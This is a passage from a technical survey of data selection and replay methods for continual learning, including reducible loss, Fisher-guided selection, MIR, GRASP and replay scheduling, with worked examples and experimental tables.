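| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.025 | 3.91 | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| New and useful | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 1.79 |
| Correct, but of a kind missing from the held-out data | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3.00 | 2.66 | 0.34 |

Ranking by current loss would put the mislabelled photo first, but ranking by reducible loss puts the useful photo first because the held-out model's low loss on it indicates that its label can be learned from other data.

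The formula answers the question of which example would most improve the current model's predictions on the held-out data. Write $H$ for the held-out labels and $e$ for the new example's label. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(H \mid D_t, e) = p(H \mid D_t)\,\frac{p(e \mid D_t, H)}{p(e \mid D_t)}$$

The logarithm of the fraction is the current loss on the example minus the loss of a model trained on both $D_t$ and the held-out data. That second model would need updating after every step, so the researchers instead train a small model once, on the held-out data alone. These shortcuts change the ranking a good deal. The rank correlation with the most faithful version they could compute fell to 0.75 when they replaced a group of five networks with a single one, and to 0.51 after all the shortcuts.

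The last row of the table shows a problem for streams. Mindermann and colleagues draw their held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, but a stream's distribution can change. If the held-out photos date from before phones had cameras, the first phone photos look much like errors, and the filter rejects data that the model needs. Whoever runs the filter would have to refresh the held-out set and retrain the second model as the stream changes.

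A fixed second model also becomes less informative as the main model overtakes it. In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the second model with a copy of the main one at regular intervals, then train it briefly on a mixture of validation data and selected data. They score individual tokens instead of whole documents. Low-scoring tokens remain in the context but don't count towards the loss.

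The clearest success for reducible loss came on Clothing-1M, a million clothing photos with unreliable labels from the web. At each step, Mindermann and colleagues scored ten photos for every one they trained on. Averaged over several networks, this took 18 times fewer training steps than random order to reach the same accuracy, and final accuracy on one network rose from 70% to 72%. The saving in computation was smaller, at 2.7 times. Computing a photo's loss takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten photos takes more than three times as much as training on one.

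### The cost of scoring

In online batch selection, the program draws a larger batch than it needs at each step, scores every example, and trains on the highest-scoring ones, as *OptiSelect* (2026) describes for language models.

For language models, much of the early gain disappeared once researchers counted the time spent on scoring. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT, an older language model, for a fixed 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. Neither reducible loss nor a rule that favours high-loss examples beat ordinary training on validation loss on any of three text collections. After six hours, ordinary training scored 77.1 on GLUE, a set of language tests, against 75.7 for reducible loss and 75.3 for the high-loss rule. After 24 hours, all three were within the margin of error. Ordinary training did as well as both rules even when the researchers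 ignored the time spent on scoring.

Kaddour and colleagues attribute some earlier claims of faster training to unfairly timed comparisons. Models usually perform best only after the learning rate has fallen to its final value. If a researcher stops the baseline when the faster method finishes, the baseline's learning rate is still high, so its result looks worse than it should.

In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) found that two newer selectors also did worse than random order given the same GPU time. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on web text and measured its loss on questions from five reasoning tests. With random order, a full run of 33.6 billion tokens took 28.8 GPU-hours and ended at a loss of 3.52. With a selector called MATES, the loss had reached only 3.57 in that time. It ended at 3.44 after the full MATES run of 76.8 GPU-hours, so the model learned more per token with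 MATES but less per hour. The other selector, OPUS, would have needed 209 GPU-hours for the same number of tokens.

Fan and Jaggi's own method scores documents with much less computation. Its score starts from the inner product between a document's gradient and the gradient on a set of target texts. This quantity also measures interference between old and new examples, so a positive value means that a training step on the document should lower the loss on the target texts. Computing it for every candidate would take as much computation as training on every candidate, so the method computes it only for the documents that the model trains on anyway, where it adds little work. It then uses the results to fit a linear model that predicts the scores of other documents from their embeddings, which are lists of 768 numbers that a frozen language model produces in advance.

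A full run took 32.6 to 43.4 GPU-hours, depending on the number of candidates, and ended with a lower loss than training in random order. When four tokens were scored for each one trained on, the model matched the final loss of random-order training after 7.6 times fewer tokens. In a live stream, embedding each arriving document would take additional compute.

### What the target lets through

A selector of this kind improves the model on text like its target but can make it worse on the rest of the stream. In one experiment, Fan and Jaggi used 721 high-quality educational web pages as the target. In another, they used a sample of ordinary web pages, which resembles the stream itself. The table gives the results for the smaller model:

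| Target | Candidate tokens per training token | Loss on general web text | Loss on educational text | Average accuracy on eight tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 1 | 2.887 | 2.862 | 43.2 |
| Educational pages | 4 | 2.997 | 2.691 | 45.0 |
| Educational pages | 16 | 3.110 | 2.588 | 45.3 |
| Educational pages | 64 | 3.166 | 2.544 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary web pages | 4 | 2.900 | 2.900 | 43.6 |
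| Ordinary web pages | 16 | 2.906 | 2.916 | 42.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 64 | 2.920 | 2.904 | 43.1 |

Selecting more strictly for educational text lowered the loss on that text and on reasoning-test questions, but raised it on general web text. When the target was ordinary pages, selection did not help, because data in random order already matches that target. Much of the filter's benefit therefore seems to come from changing the mixture of text, and someone who knows the desired mixture can partly do this without any scores. Training only on educational pages raised the test average to 45.1%, although the selector still did better at its stricter settings.

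Selection can also amplify an imbalance in the stream. In a test with six languages, about half of the stream was Chinese, while the target was balanced across the languages. At one setting, the selector raised the share of Chinese to about 80%, and the loss on the other five languages rose.

How quickly the scorer forgets old scores also matters. When Fan and Jaggi limited the supply to 10 billion tokens, so that documents had to repeat, a scorer with a decay factor of 0.999 per update kept choosing the same narrow set, and the model overfitted. At that factor, a score loses half its weight after about 690 updates. The best factor was 0.9, which halves the weight after about seven updates.

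### When half a batch beats the whole batch

Discarding part of a batch can help even when computation is unlimited, because fewer but cleaner examples may give a more accurate update. Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for a simple case in which every example's gradient is the same true signal plus random noise, and examples differ in their signal-to-noise ratio. The best half of the batch gives a more accurate update than the whole batch only if the average ratio in that half is more than twice the harmonic mean of the ratios over the whole batch.

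For four examples with ratios of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the two highest ratios average 4 and the harmonic mean of all four is 1.6. The quotient is 2.5, so updating on only the better half works better than updating on the whole batch. With ratios of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the quotient is 1.5, and discarding any of the examples makes the update worse.

LOOM scores an example mainly by how well its gradient agrees with the average gradient of the *other* candidates in the batch. Earlier methods included the example itself in the average, so an example with large random noise scored higher because the same noise was in the average.

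The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on four tasks and kept 64 of every 128 candidates. Average accuracy was 52.6% when they chose the 64 at random, 52.8% when they chose those with the highest losses, 53.7% with reducible loss and 56.5% with LOOM. Training on all 128 gave 54.2%. Each LOOM step takes about 5% longer than an ordinary training step because LOOM computes gradients for all 128 candidates, but LOOM matched the final accuracy of ordinary training after 57% of the steps.

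Filtering new data by its agreement with the majority is risky when the stream is changing. When Chen and colleagues pooled all four tasks, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest one, which made up 5% of the data. They fixed this by scoring each source separately, which works only if the sources are known. New kinds of data usually arrive as a small minority of a batch, so LOOM would tend to reject them at first.

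### Fisher information and the two views of a gradient

None of these scores measures directly whether a document would disturb what the model already knows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, designed a filter for this purpose. It uses Fisher information, which, as in regularisation methods, shows how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter. The researchers estimate it as the average squared gradient over $M$ reference documents $z_j$:

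$$\Lambda_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell(z_j;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)^2$$

The reference documents represent the abilities that the model should keep. The researchers used 50,000 pages of general text for their smaller model. A large $\Lambda_i$ means that changing parameter $i$ has a large effect on how the model handles such text, while a parameter with $\Lambda_i$ near zero appears to have room for new content.

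Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the regularisation methods, uses the same numbers during training, in a penalty proportional to $\sum_i \Lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$, where $\theta_i^0$ is the old value. The selector instead applies the numbers before training, to choose the text. For a document with gradient $g$, the program computes two reweighted versions:

$$g_{\text{anc}} = \sqrt{\Lambda}\; g \qquad\qquad g_{\text{fr}} = g / \sqrt{\Lambda}$$

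The anchor view enlarges the gradient's components on important parameters, and the frontier view enlarges the rest. Suppose a model has two parameters with $\Lambda = (4, 0.25)$. Document P has gradient $(1, 0)$, so its anchor view is $(2, 0)$ and its frontier view is $(0.5, 0)$. Document Q has gradient $(0, 1)$, so its anchor view is $(0, 0.5)$ and its frontier view is $(0, 2)$.

### Choosing a varied set

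Picking the documents with the largest values would fill the budget with near-copies. Zhao and colleagues therefore score a whole set $S$ with logarithms of determinants:

$$f(S) = \log\det\Big(I + \beta\sum_{x\in S} g_{\text{anc}}g_{\text{anc}}^{\top}\Big) + \alpha\log\det\Big(I + \gamma\sum_{x\in S} g_{\text{fr}}g_{\text{fr}}^{\top}\Big)$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight and scale of the two terms, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each determinant grows when the gradients in the set are large and point in different directions.

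With all three constants at 1, P alone has value $\log 5 + \log 1.25 = 1.83$, and so does Q. Adding a second copy of P raises the value by only $\log 1.8 + \log 1.2 = 0.77$, while adding Q instead raises it by the full 1.83. Functions like this, in which the value an item adds can shrink but never grow as the set gets larger, are called submodular.

The formula uses a gradient $g$ only through the product $gg^{\top}$, which is the same for $g$ and $-g$, so a document that strengthens an old ability gets the same score as one that damages it by the same amount. The anchor term also gives higher scores to documents with large gradients on important parameters, although the stated aim is to protect those parameters. Documents that score highly on this term may exercise the model in much the same way as the reference text and so keep old abilities in use, but the evidence for the term comes from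 experiments.

### Sieve-Streaming

The best set would normally require repeated comparisons among all the candidates. The researchers instead use an existing algorithm, Sieve-Streaming, which looks at each candidate once. The program keeps several sets, called sieves, side by side. Each sieve starts from a different guess $v$ at the value of the best possible set of $k$ documents. When document $x$ arrives, a sieve that still has room accepts it if

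$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; \frac{v/2 - f(S)}{k - |S|}$$

The left side is the document's marginal gain, and the right side is the average gain needed from each remaining place for the set to reach half of $v$. At the end of the stream, the program returns the sieve with the highest value.

Take a budget of two documents and a stream of P, a copy of P, and then Q:

| Guess $v$ | First P (gain 1.83) | Copy of P (gain 0.77) | Q | Final value |
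|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | needs 1.00, accepted | needs 0.17, accepted | no room | 2.60 |
| 6 | needs 1.50, accepted | needs 1.17, rejected | needs 1.17, gains 1.83, accepted | 3.67 |

The program returns the second sieve, which in this example holds the best possible pair. In general, the method guarantees slightly less than half of the best value. In a test on 10,000 candidates with room for 1,000, the sets reached 94.6% to 99.1% of the value that a slow greedy search found, and a finer grid of guesses gave better results.

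To reduce computation, the program computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter, which it first trains for 200 steps on medical text, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also discards documents with extremely low or high perplexity before computing their gradients. Perplexity works better as a rough first screen for text that is too easy or too strange than as a way to rank the remaining documents.

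The method passes over the stream once, scoring every document with the same frozen checkpoint. Training starts only after it has selected a set of documents. Applying it to an endless stream would require dividing the stream into segments and recomputing the checkpoint and the Fisher values between them.

### Results on medical text

Zhao and colleagues trained TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of medical papers and abstracts, and Llama-3.1-8B on 10 billion. They measured adaptation as the average gain on medical question-answering tests and forgetting as the average loss on five general tests, both in percentage points compared with the model before training. The tests differed between the two models.

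| Text used for training | TinyLlama: adaptation | TinyLlama: forgetting | Llama-3.1-8B: adaptation | Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random medical text | +0.2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest perplexity | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Highest perplexity | +1.3 | 5.2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Medical text with general replay | −2.6 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Medical text with the EWC penalty | −0.4 | 1.4 | not run | not run |
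| Fisher-guided selection | +5.5 | 0.4 | +4.4 | 0.1 |

The perplexity filters again show that loss is an ambiguous guide to which text to keep. The models learned little from familiar text. They learned more from surprising text, but it also did more damage. Only the Fisher-guided selector beat randomly chosen text by a wide margin on both learning and damage.

Some of these differences are small compared with the tests' margins of error, which for TinyLlama are about two points on one medical test and almost four on the other, so the order of the weaker methods could be due to chance. The selector's forgetting score of 0.4 also averages a drop of 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, a school science test, with a gain of 2.7 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

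The researchers then removed parts of the selector, using TinyLlama:

| Version | Adaptation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full selector | +5.5 | 0.4 |
| Without the anchor view | +4.2 | 5.0 |
| Without the frontier view | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| Without Fisher weights (two versions) | +1.5 and +2.0 | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| Highest individual scores, ignoring overlap | +3.0 | 2.2 |

The two views work roughly as designed, since dropping the frontier view stopped most of the learning and dropping the anchor view brought back the forgetting. Without the anchor view, the model forgot more than it did on random medical text. Evidently, changing parameters with low Fisher values to learn new content can still do harm. One likely reason is that Fisher values describe only small changes around one checkpoint, and training on billions of tokens moves the model further than that.

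All of this evidence concerns one subject and training through a LoRA add-on. Zhao and colleagues also adapted four other selection methods to the task. The best, SPICE, reached +3.6 with a forgetting score of 2.6, but none of the four was designed to limit forgetting.

### Why replay displaced new learning

Replay kept forgetting low, as it did in the experiments on small memories, but it also lowered adaptation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower adaptation to dilution. Under a fixed budget of 10 billion tokens, a replay share of 30% leaves only 7 billion tokens of medical text. As they raised the share from 0% to 50%, both forgetting and adaptation fell. Self-generated replay would face the same trade-off, since training on generated text also uses up steps.

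Training loss is misleading here. It ended near 2.10 with no replay, 1.68 with 30% replay, and 1.47 with 50% replay. More replay lowered the loss because general text is familiar to the model and easy to predict, so the lower loss is not evidence of more medical knowledge.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because replay left both models worse at medical questions than before training. Having fewer medical tokens should shrink a gain, not turn it into a loss. Random medical text without replay hardly improved the scores, so there was little gain to dilute.

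Even a large replay run did not catch up with a small selected set on TinyLlama:

| Training tokens | Replay: adaptation | Replay: forgetting | Selector: adaptation | Selector: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −3.5 | 1.2 | +3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 billion | −2.9 | 1.0 | +4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 billion | −2.6 | 0.9 | +5.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 billion | −2.0 | 0.8 | not run | not run |

The selector with 1 billion tokens beat replay with 10 billion on both measures. The selector took 69 GPU-hours and replay took 271, a ratio of 3.9 rather than 10, because the selector also has to score documents that it then rejects. At 4 billion tokens, selection took about 42% of the selector's total time.

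The comparison also changes selection and replay at once, since the replay runs used unselected medical text. It shows that selection beat replay in this setting, but not how much replay would help with well-selected text.

### Removing duplicates and test items

Duplicates waste training steps and can also distort scores. LOOM measures how well each example agrees with the others in its batch, so several near-copies of a document in the same batch inflate its score. Chen and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first.

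Test items do a different kind of harm. If the stream contains the questions and answers of a later test, a high score may reflect memory. Medical papers carry a particular risk, because PubMedQA, one of the tests that Zhao and colleagues used, takes each question from the title of a paper and each answer from the conclusion of its abstract. A good selector might even make the problem worse by favouring documents that resemble the test. The researchers therefore ran three filters over their medical text before any method, including the baselines, received it:

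| Filter | Rule | Documents removed | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | Remove papers from which PubMedQA or BioASQ, a second medical test, took its questions | 298,142 | 0.99% |
| 13-gram overlap | Remove documents that share any 13 consecutive words with a test item | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Near-duplicates | Remove documents that are almost the same as another one | 96,318 | 0.32% |
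| Total | | 807,365 | 2.68% |

The 13-gram filter catches passages copied into other papers, which a list of sources would miss. Two authors seldom write the same 13 words in a row independently, except in stock phrases. A paraphrase of a test item, or a copy with a word changed every dozen words, would pass the filter.

The third filter lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and computes the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The limit was 0.8. Two 200-word documents that differ in one word near the middle have 196 runs each and share 191, so their similarity is 191/201, or 0.95, and the filter removes one copy. Two 20-word texts that differ in one middle word share only 11 of 21 runs, so their similarity is 0.52 and the filter keeps both.

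Some 30 million documents form about 450 trillion pairs. The program avoids comparing them all by using MinHash, which gives each run of text a random number and records the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 128 random numberings gives each document a short fingerprint, and the program compares only documents whose fingerprints partly match. A learner on a stream can keep the fingerprints after discarding the text. At 512 bytes each, the fingerprints for 30 million documents take up about 15 gigabytes.

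These filters can remove only the test items that their owner knows about. They also don't detect AI-written text in web crawls, because that text may not copy any existing document. The Llama-3.1-8B results offer a partial check on the medical findings. Two of the three medical tests run on that model come from licensing and entrance exams, not research papers, so the stream is unlikely to contain copies of their source documents. The selector still raised scores on these two tests by 4.9 and 4.1 points.

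## Choosing what to replay when compute is limited

A learner that can afford to store everything still can't afford to train on all of it. The prices Prabhu and colleagues give for the CLEAR photos are typical in this respect. For a stream built from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, storing the photos costs 66 cents a month and the training run costs about 500 dollars. The learner therefore has to decide which stored examples to use its limited training steps on.

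### A fixed number of training steps

In one set of tests, the learner keeps the whole stream but can take only 400 training steps per time step on streams made from ImageNet, and 100 on a stream of 580,000 landmark photos in upload order. After the first few time steps, these steps are enough to revisit 25% to 50% of the stored images once.

When compute is fixed, any extra computation a method does leaves it fewer training steps. If scoring an image takes a third as much compute as training on it, a rule that scores three stored images for each one it selects uses half its budget on scoring. Prabhu and colleagues gave such rules 200 steps and random replay 400. They gave 267 to distillation methods, which also run each image through an older copy of the model and penalise disagreement with it.

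In experiments totalling more than 1,500 GPU-hours, none of the published methods tested beat simple random replay. Rules that favoured images with a high loss, an uncertain prediction or a position near a cluster centre all did worse than uniform sampling. One of the best distillation methods trailed random replay by about a point on the two ImageNet streams and by much more on the landmarks stream, where it reached 26.4% against 35.7%. Its final gap on the landmarks stream was 11.4 points with 40 training steps per time step and 3.9 points with 400, so the shortage of training steps was probably the main problem.

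Drawing equal numbers of examples from each class takes little extra compute, and it beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points on one ImageNet stream. Distillation did not beat this class-balanced baseline.

When compute is limited, a learner can also train fewer parameters. Training only the last layer allowed three times as many steps, but it ended 23.7 points behind full training when the network was pretrained on ImageNet. The gap was 9.5 points when the network was also pretrained on a billion Instagram photos. On average over the stream, training only the last layer of this second network beat training all of the first by 8.1 points.

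The study leaves out several of the best-known selection rules, including GSS, OCS and InfoRS, because the researchers judged that these rules could not scale to large datasets or work outside class-incremental streams. Its negative result therefore covers simple scoring rules, not more elaborate ones. In the experiments, every photo also arrives with a label, and the stream pauses while the learner uses up its training steps.

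### Replaying what the next step would damage

Random replay spends many steps on examples that the model still handles well. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, proposed a rule, MIR, that looks for the stored examples the next update would harm. Reservoir sampling fills the memory, so the rule affects only replay. For each batch of ten new examples, it works like this:

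1. Take a trial step on the new examples alone, which gives parameters $\theta^v = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$.
2. Draw 50 stored examples at random and compute how much the trial step raised the loss on each:

$$s(x) = \ell(f(x;\theta^v), y) - \ell(f(x;\theta), y)$$

3. Undo the trial step. Then train on the new examples together with the ten stored ones whose loss rose most.

The two-weight model from earlier has just learned example A, so $w = (1, 0)$. Example B arrives, with input $(1, 1)$ and answer 0. The memory holds A and another example F, with input $(1, -1)$ and answer 2. The trial step moves the weights to $(0.8, -0.2)$, which raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.04 and leaves the loss on F at 1. A rule that replays the example with the highest loss would pick F, but MIR picks A because its loss increased more. Comparing gradients would not have singled out A, because its gradient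 is zero at $(1, 0)$.

On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with 100 stored photos per class, MIR reached 47.6% accuracy against 41.3% for random replay, and its forgetting score was 17.4 points against 23.3. With 20 photos per class, the accuracy gain was 2.3 points. On a stream of 20 tasks from MiniImageNet, another set of small photos, MIR's forgetting score was 5.5 points lower than random replay's, but its accuracy was only half a point higher. In all these comparisons, both methods made the same number of updates, and the extra computation MIR needs for the trial step and the scores was not counted.

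### When the stream does not wait

Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, penalize methods for this extra work. For example, if a site receives 350,000 posts a minute and a method takes ten minutes to train on one minute of posts, an outdated model has to screen about three million more posts.

Their protocol uses CLOC, a stream of 39 million photos in time order, and the model has to predict which of 712 regions each photo comes from. At each step, 128 photos arrive, and the model receives the correct regions only after making its predictions. Plain replay trains on these photos and 128 stored ones, and the researchers assume it just keeps pace with the stream. A method that needs $k$ times as much computation finishes one update every $k$ steps and skips the batches in between, so a method twice as slow trains on half the stream.

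| Method | Computation relative to plain replay | Share of the stream it trains on | Average accuracy on the next photos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | all | 20.3 |
| ACE, replay with a modified loss | 1 | all | 19.4 |
| LwF, distillation | 1.33 | 3/4 | 18.7 |
| RWalk, a penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 1/2 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 2/5 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS, three copies with different learning rates | 3 | 1/3 | 13.6 |
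| GSS | 6 | 1/6 | 9.1 |

The more compute a method needs, the less accurate it is, with few exceptions. This is only partly because slower methods skip photos. Plain replay still beat every rival when it was slowed down to train on as few photos as that rival, with several updates on each batch.

In another experiment, the stream was slow enough for every method to train on all of it. RWalk then beat plain replay, which is the result most papers would have reported. But plain replay was idle half the time, and when it used that time for additional updates, it clearly beat RWalk. With matched computation, it also beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

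In MIR's own CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, MIR with one update per batch did much better than random replay with five, although the five updates take about twice as much computation as one MIR step. Five updates raised random replay's accuracy only from 41.3% to 42.4%. Differences between the two tests could explain this. The CIFAR-10 memory held 1,000 photos, so extra random replay mostly repeated the same few images, whereas the CLOC memory held 40,000 and new places kept appearing. CIFAR-10 accuracy also covers old classes at the end of the stream, which MIR protects. The CLOC score covers only the photos that arrive next, so it favors fast adaptation and is a poor measure of forgetting. MIR may therefore be worth the extra computation when the memory is small and old classes matter, but the evidence is against it for large, fast streams.

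### Easy examples first

A retrieval rule that needs almost no computation could avoid this problem. *GRASP* (Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, 2025) starts each training session with typical examples and moves on to unusual ones. Before a session, it averages the network's features over the stored examples of each class to get a prototype. It then computes each example's distance from its class prototype as one minus the cosine similarity between the example's features and the prototype. It cycles through the classes, picking one example from each with probability inversely proportional to distance. After a pick, it adds the largest distance in the class to that example's distance, so the example is less likely to come up again soon.

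Suppose a class has three stored photos at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their chances of being picked are 57%, 29% and 14%. If the program picks the first photo, its distance becomes 0.5, and the chances change to 21%, 53% and 26%. If the program picks the second photo next, its distance becomes 0.7, and the third photo, the most unusual of the three, becomes the most likely choice, at 42%.

Harun and colleagues compared GRASP with other rules on 300 ImageNet classes. The network had pretrained on the first 100 and learned the rest in four sessions, replaying stored features instead of photos. Every rule got the same number of updates, and the table shows some of the results:

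| Replay rule | Final accuracy, everything stored (%) | Final accuracy, limited memory (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 72.3 | 68.2 | 0.30 |
| Class-balanced | 72.6 | 68.1 | 0.32 |
| Always favour typical examples | 72.0 | 68.6 | 0.33 |
| Always favour unusual examples | 71.9 | 67.6 | 0.33 |
| Highest loss | 68.9 | 64.6 | 0.41 |
| MIR | 71.4 | 67.9 | 1.74 |
| ASER, which scores examples by their estimated contribution to accuracy | 69.1 | 66.1 | 5.91 |
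| GRASP | 73.7 | 69.1 | 0.33 |

MIR and ASER did worse than random choice here, even though the comparison did not count the extra time they took. GRASP beat class-balanced replay by about a point, and by 1.3 points on all 1,000 classes (62.1% versus 60.8%), with standard deviations of 0.1 or less over three runs. It matched class-balanced replay with 40% fewer updates and 36% less training time.

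Harun and colleagues attribute GRASP's gain to reduced drift in the network's representations of old classes. While the network learned two tasks in turn, these representations drifted 42% less with GRASP than with class-balanced replay on the first task and 25% less on the second, while MIR and ASER increased the drift. Typical examples probably disturb the network less at the start of a session, when new classes have just arrived. But GRASP also gained 1.7 points on a stream of randomly mixed classes, where forgetting is slight, compared with 1.5 on the class-incremental stream with the same memory limit. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a better training order in general rather than from protection against forgetting.

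GRASP measures difficulty by distance to a class prototype, which makes sense only for data with classes, so it would need another measure for ordinary text. GRASP also replays rare kinds of examples late. For example, in a camera class made up mostly of stand-alone cameras, a phone lies far from the prototype, and the learner may never replay it in a short session.

When a learner replays little, favouring recent examples can also help. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies programs that learn by trial and error and replay records of their own attempts. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, the programs scored 90% when replay favoured recent records and 88% when it was uniform.

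### How long a class waits for its next replay

Class-balanced replay makes each class appear equally often on average, but random draws can still leave a class out for a long time. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, call the number of steps between two appearances the rehearsal gap. Suppose the memory holds 200 classes and each step replays examples from eight of them. With independent draws, a class appears in each step with probability 0.04, so its average gap is 25 steps. The chance of a gap longer than 100 steps is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7%, so such gaps are not rare over a long stream with 200 classes. In a simulation of 3,000 steps, the longest gap was 263 steps.

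Their alternative, randomised-pass replay, treats the classes as a deck of cards. The program shuffles the deck, deals eight classes per step without putting them back, and reshuffles when the deck is empty. With $C$ classes and $b$ dealt per step, no gap can exceed

$$2\left\lceil \frac{C}{b} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 classes and eight per step, a pass takes 25 steps. The longest gap occurs when a class comes up in the first step of one pass and the last step of the next, which are 49 steps apart. The average gap stays at 25. The rule needs no extra replay or scoring, but it can only bring back classes that are still in the memory.

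The shorter gaps raised accuracy in some conditions only. The table gives the change in final accuracy compared with independent class-balanced draws, over ten paired runs:

| Network | Stream | Classes or examples replayed per step | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | CIFAR-100, balanced | 8 | +1.19 |
| Untrained | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 8 | +1.40 |
| Untrained | CIFAR-100, very imbalanced | 8 | +0.72 |
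| Untrained | Tiny-ImageNet, imbalanced | 8 | +1.67 |
| Pretrained | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 8 | +2.08 |
| Pretrained | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 32 | −0.14 |
| Pretrained | CIFAR-100, balanced | 8 | +0.66 |
| Pretrained | CIFAR-100, balanced | 32 | −1.09 |

The 95% intervals for the changes of −0.14 and +0.66 include zero, but the loss of 1.09 points seems to be real. With 32 examples per step, independent draws seldom leave a class out for long, so there is little for the schedule to correct. The gains for untrained networks also start from very low accuracies of 8% to 19%, because these networks see each example once and replay very little.

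Dai and colleagues suggest a mechanism for learners that use the ACE loss. This loss ignores old classes that are missing from the new batch, so only replay affects their scores. When a class is missing from the replay batch as well, every update lowers its bias, a constant that the classifier adds to the class's score. They measured this effect, and it grew with the length of the gap between the class's appearances in replay. Removing ACE's special treatment of missing classes removed most of the accuracy gain. However, the main experiments used a classifier without biases, so this can't be the full explanation there. Gap length alone doesn't explain the results either. Replaying the classes in a fixed order gave even shorter gaps than shuffling them, but usually lower accuracy, perhaps because the same classes then always appear together.

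### How much to replay

The learner also has to divide its steps between old and new data. Developers usually fix the share of replay in advance, even though a model forgets some subjects faster than others and forgets little at the start. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let new and old text compete for the same places in each training batch. They score both with a version of reducible loss, the score that Mindermann and colleagues developed for filtering new data:

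$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new text} \\ \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{for old text} \end{cases}$$

A new text's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist, a copy of the model that has already trained on the new subject. This estimates how much the model could still learn from the text. An old text's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, before any of this training, which estimates how much the model has forgotten. Suppose a legal ruling has a loss of 2.5 now and 1.9 under the specialist, the loss on an old page of computer code has risen from 1.0 to 1.3, and the loss on an old encyclopedia article has stayed at 2.0. The scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the ruling goes into the batch first and the code second. At the start, all old texts score zero, so the model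 trains almost entirely on new ones. Old texts enter the batches as the model starts to forget them.

The researchers adapted NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to legal text. Loss on general text rose by 0.071, which was 43% less than the 0.125 rise with a fixed replay share of 10% and equal learning of the legal text. The average drop on a set of question tests was 4.9 points instead of 6.7. When they adapted the model to German, replay settled at 24% of the training text overall, with the largest shares going to the subjects the model would otherwise have forgotten most.

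This comparison matches the number of tokens each model trains on, but not total computation. The program scores two candidates for each text it trains on, which adds roughly two-thirds to the computation of a training step. The developer first has to train the specialist on the new subject until it stops improving, which also takes a complete training run. The method may still take less computation than trying several fixed shares. It is harder to use on a live stream, because the specialist would have to train on data that has not arrived yet.

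When the total amount of replay is fixed, each subject also gets less of it as subjects accumulate. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a language model that learns one subject after another from a series of expert models. When all earlier subjects shared one replay budget, three replay methods lost between 2.9 and 3.5 points from the third stage to the fifth. Giving each subject its own fixed amount of replay raised the final scores of two methods by 1.6 and 2.3 points, but the number of replay steps then grows with every new subject.

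### When the memory is large enough

The experiments in *Forget Forgetting* take the opposite approach and let training time grow with the memory. The stream is CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, and the memory holds between 4% and 80% of the old photos. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | 20 photos per class (4%) | 80 (16%) | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
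| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| WA, which rescales the last layer | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| FOSTER, which enlarges the network | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |

With little memory, the specialised methods lead plain replay by 13 to 18 points. With memory at 40% and above, plain replay matches or beats WA, and FOSTER leads it by less than two points while taking four to five times as long to train.

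Forgetting is then small, but accuracy on new tasks falls as the memory grows. One reason is that new photos become a smaller share of the training data. The tenth task has 5,000 new photos. With 20 stored photos for each of the 90 old classes, the new photos make up 74% of the training data, but with 400 stored photos per class they make up 12%. The model already fits the old photos, so their gradients are small, and averaging them with the gradients of a few new photos makes each update small too.

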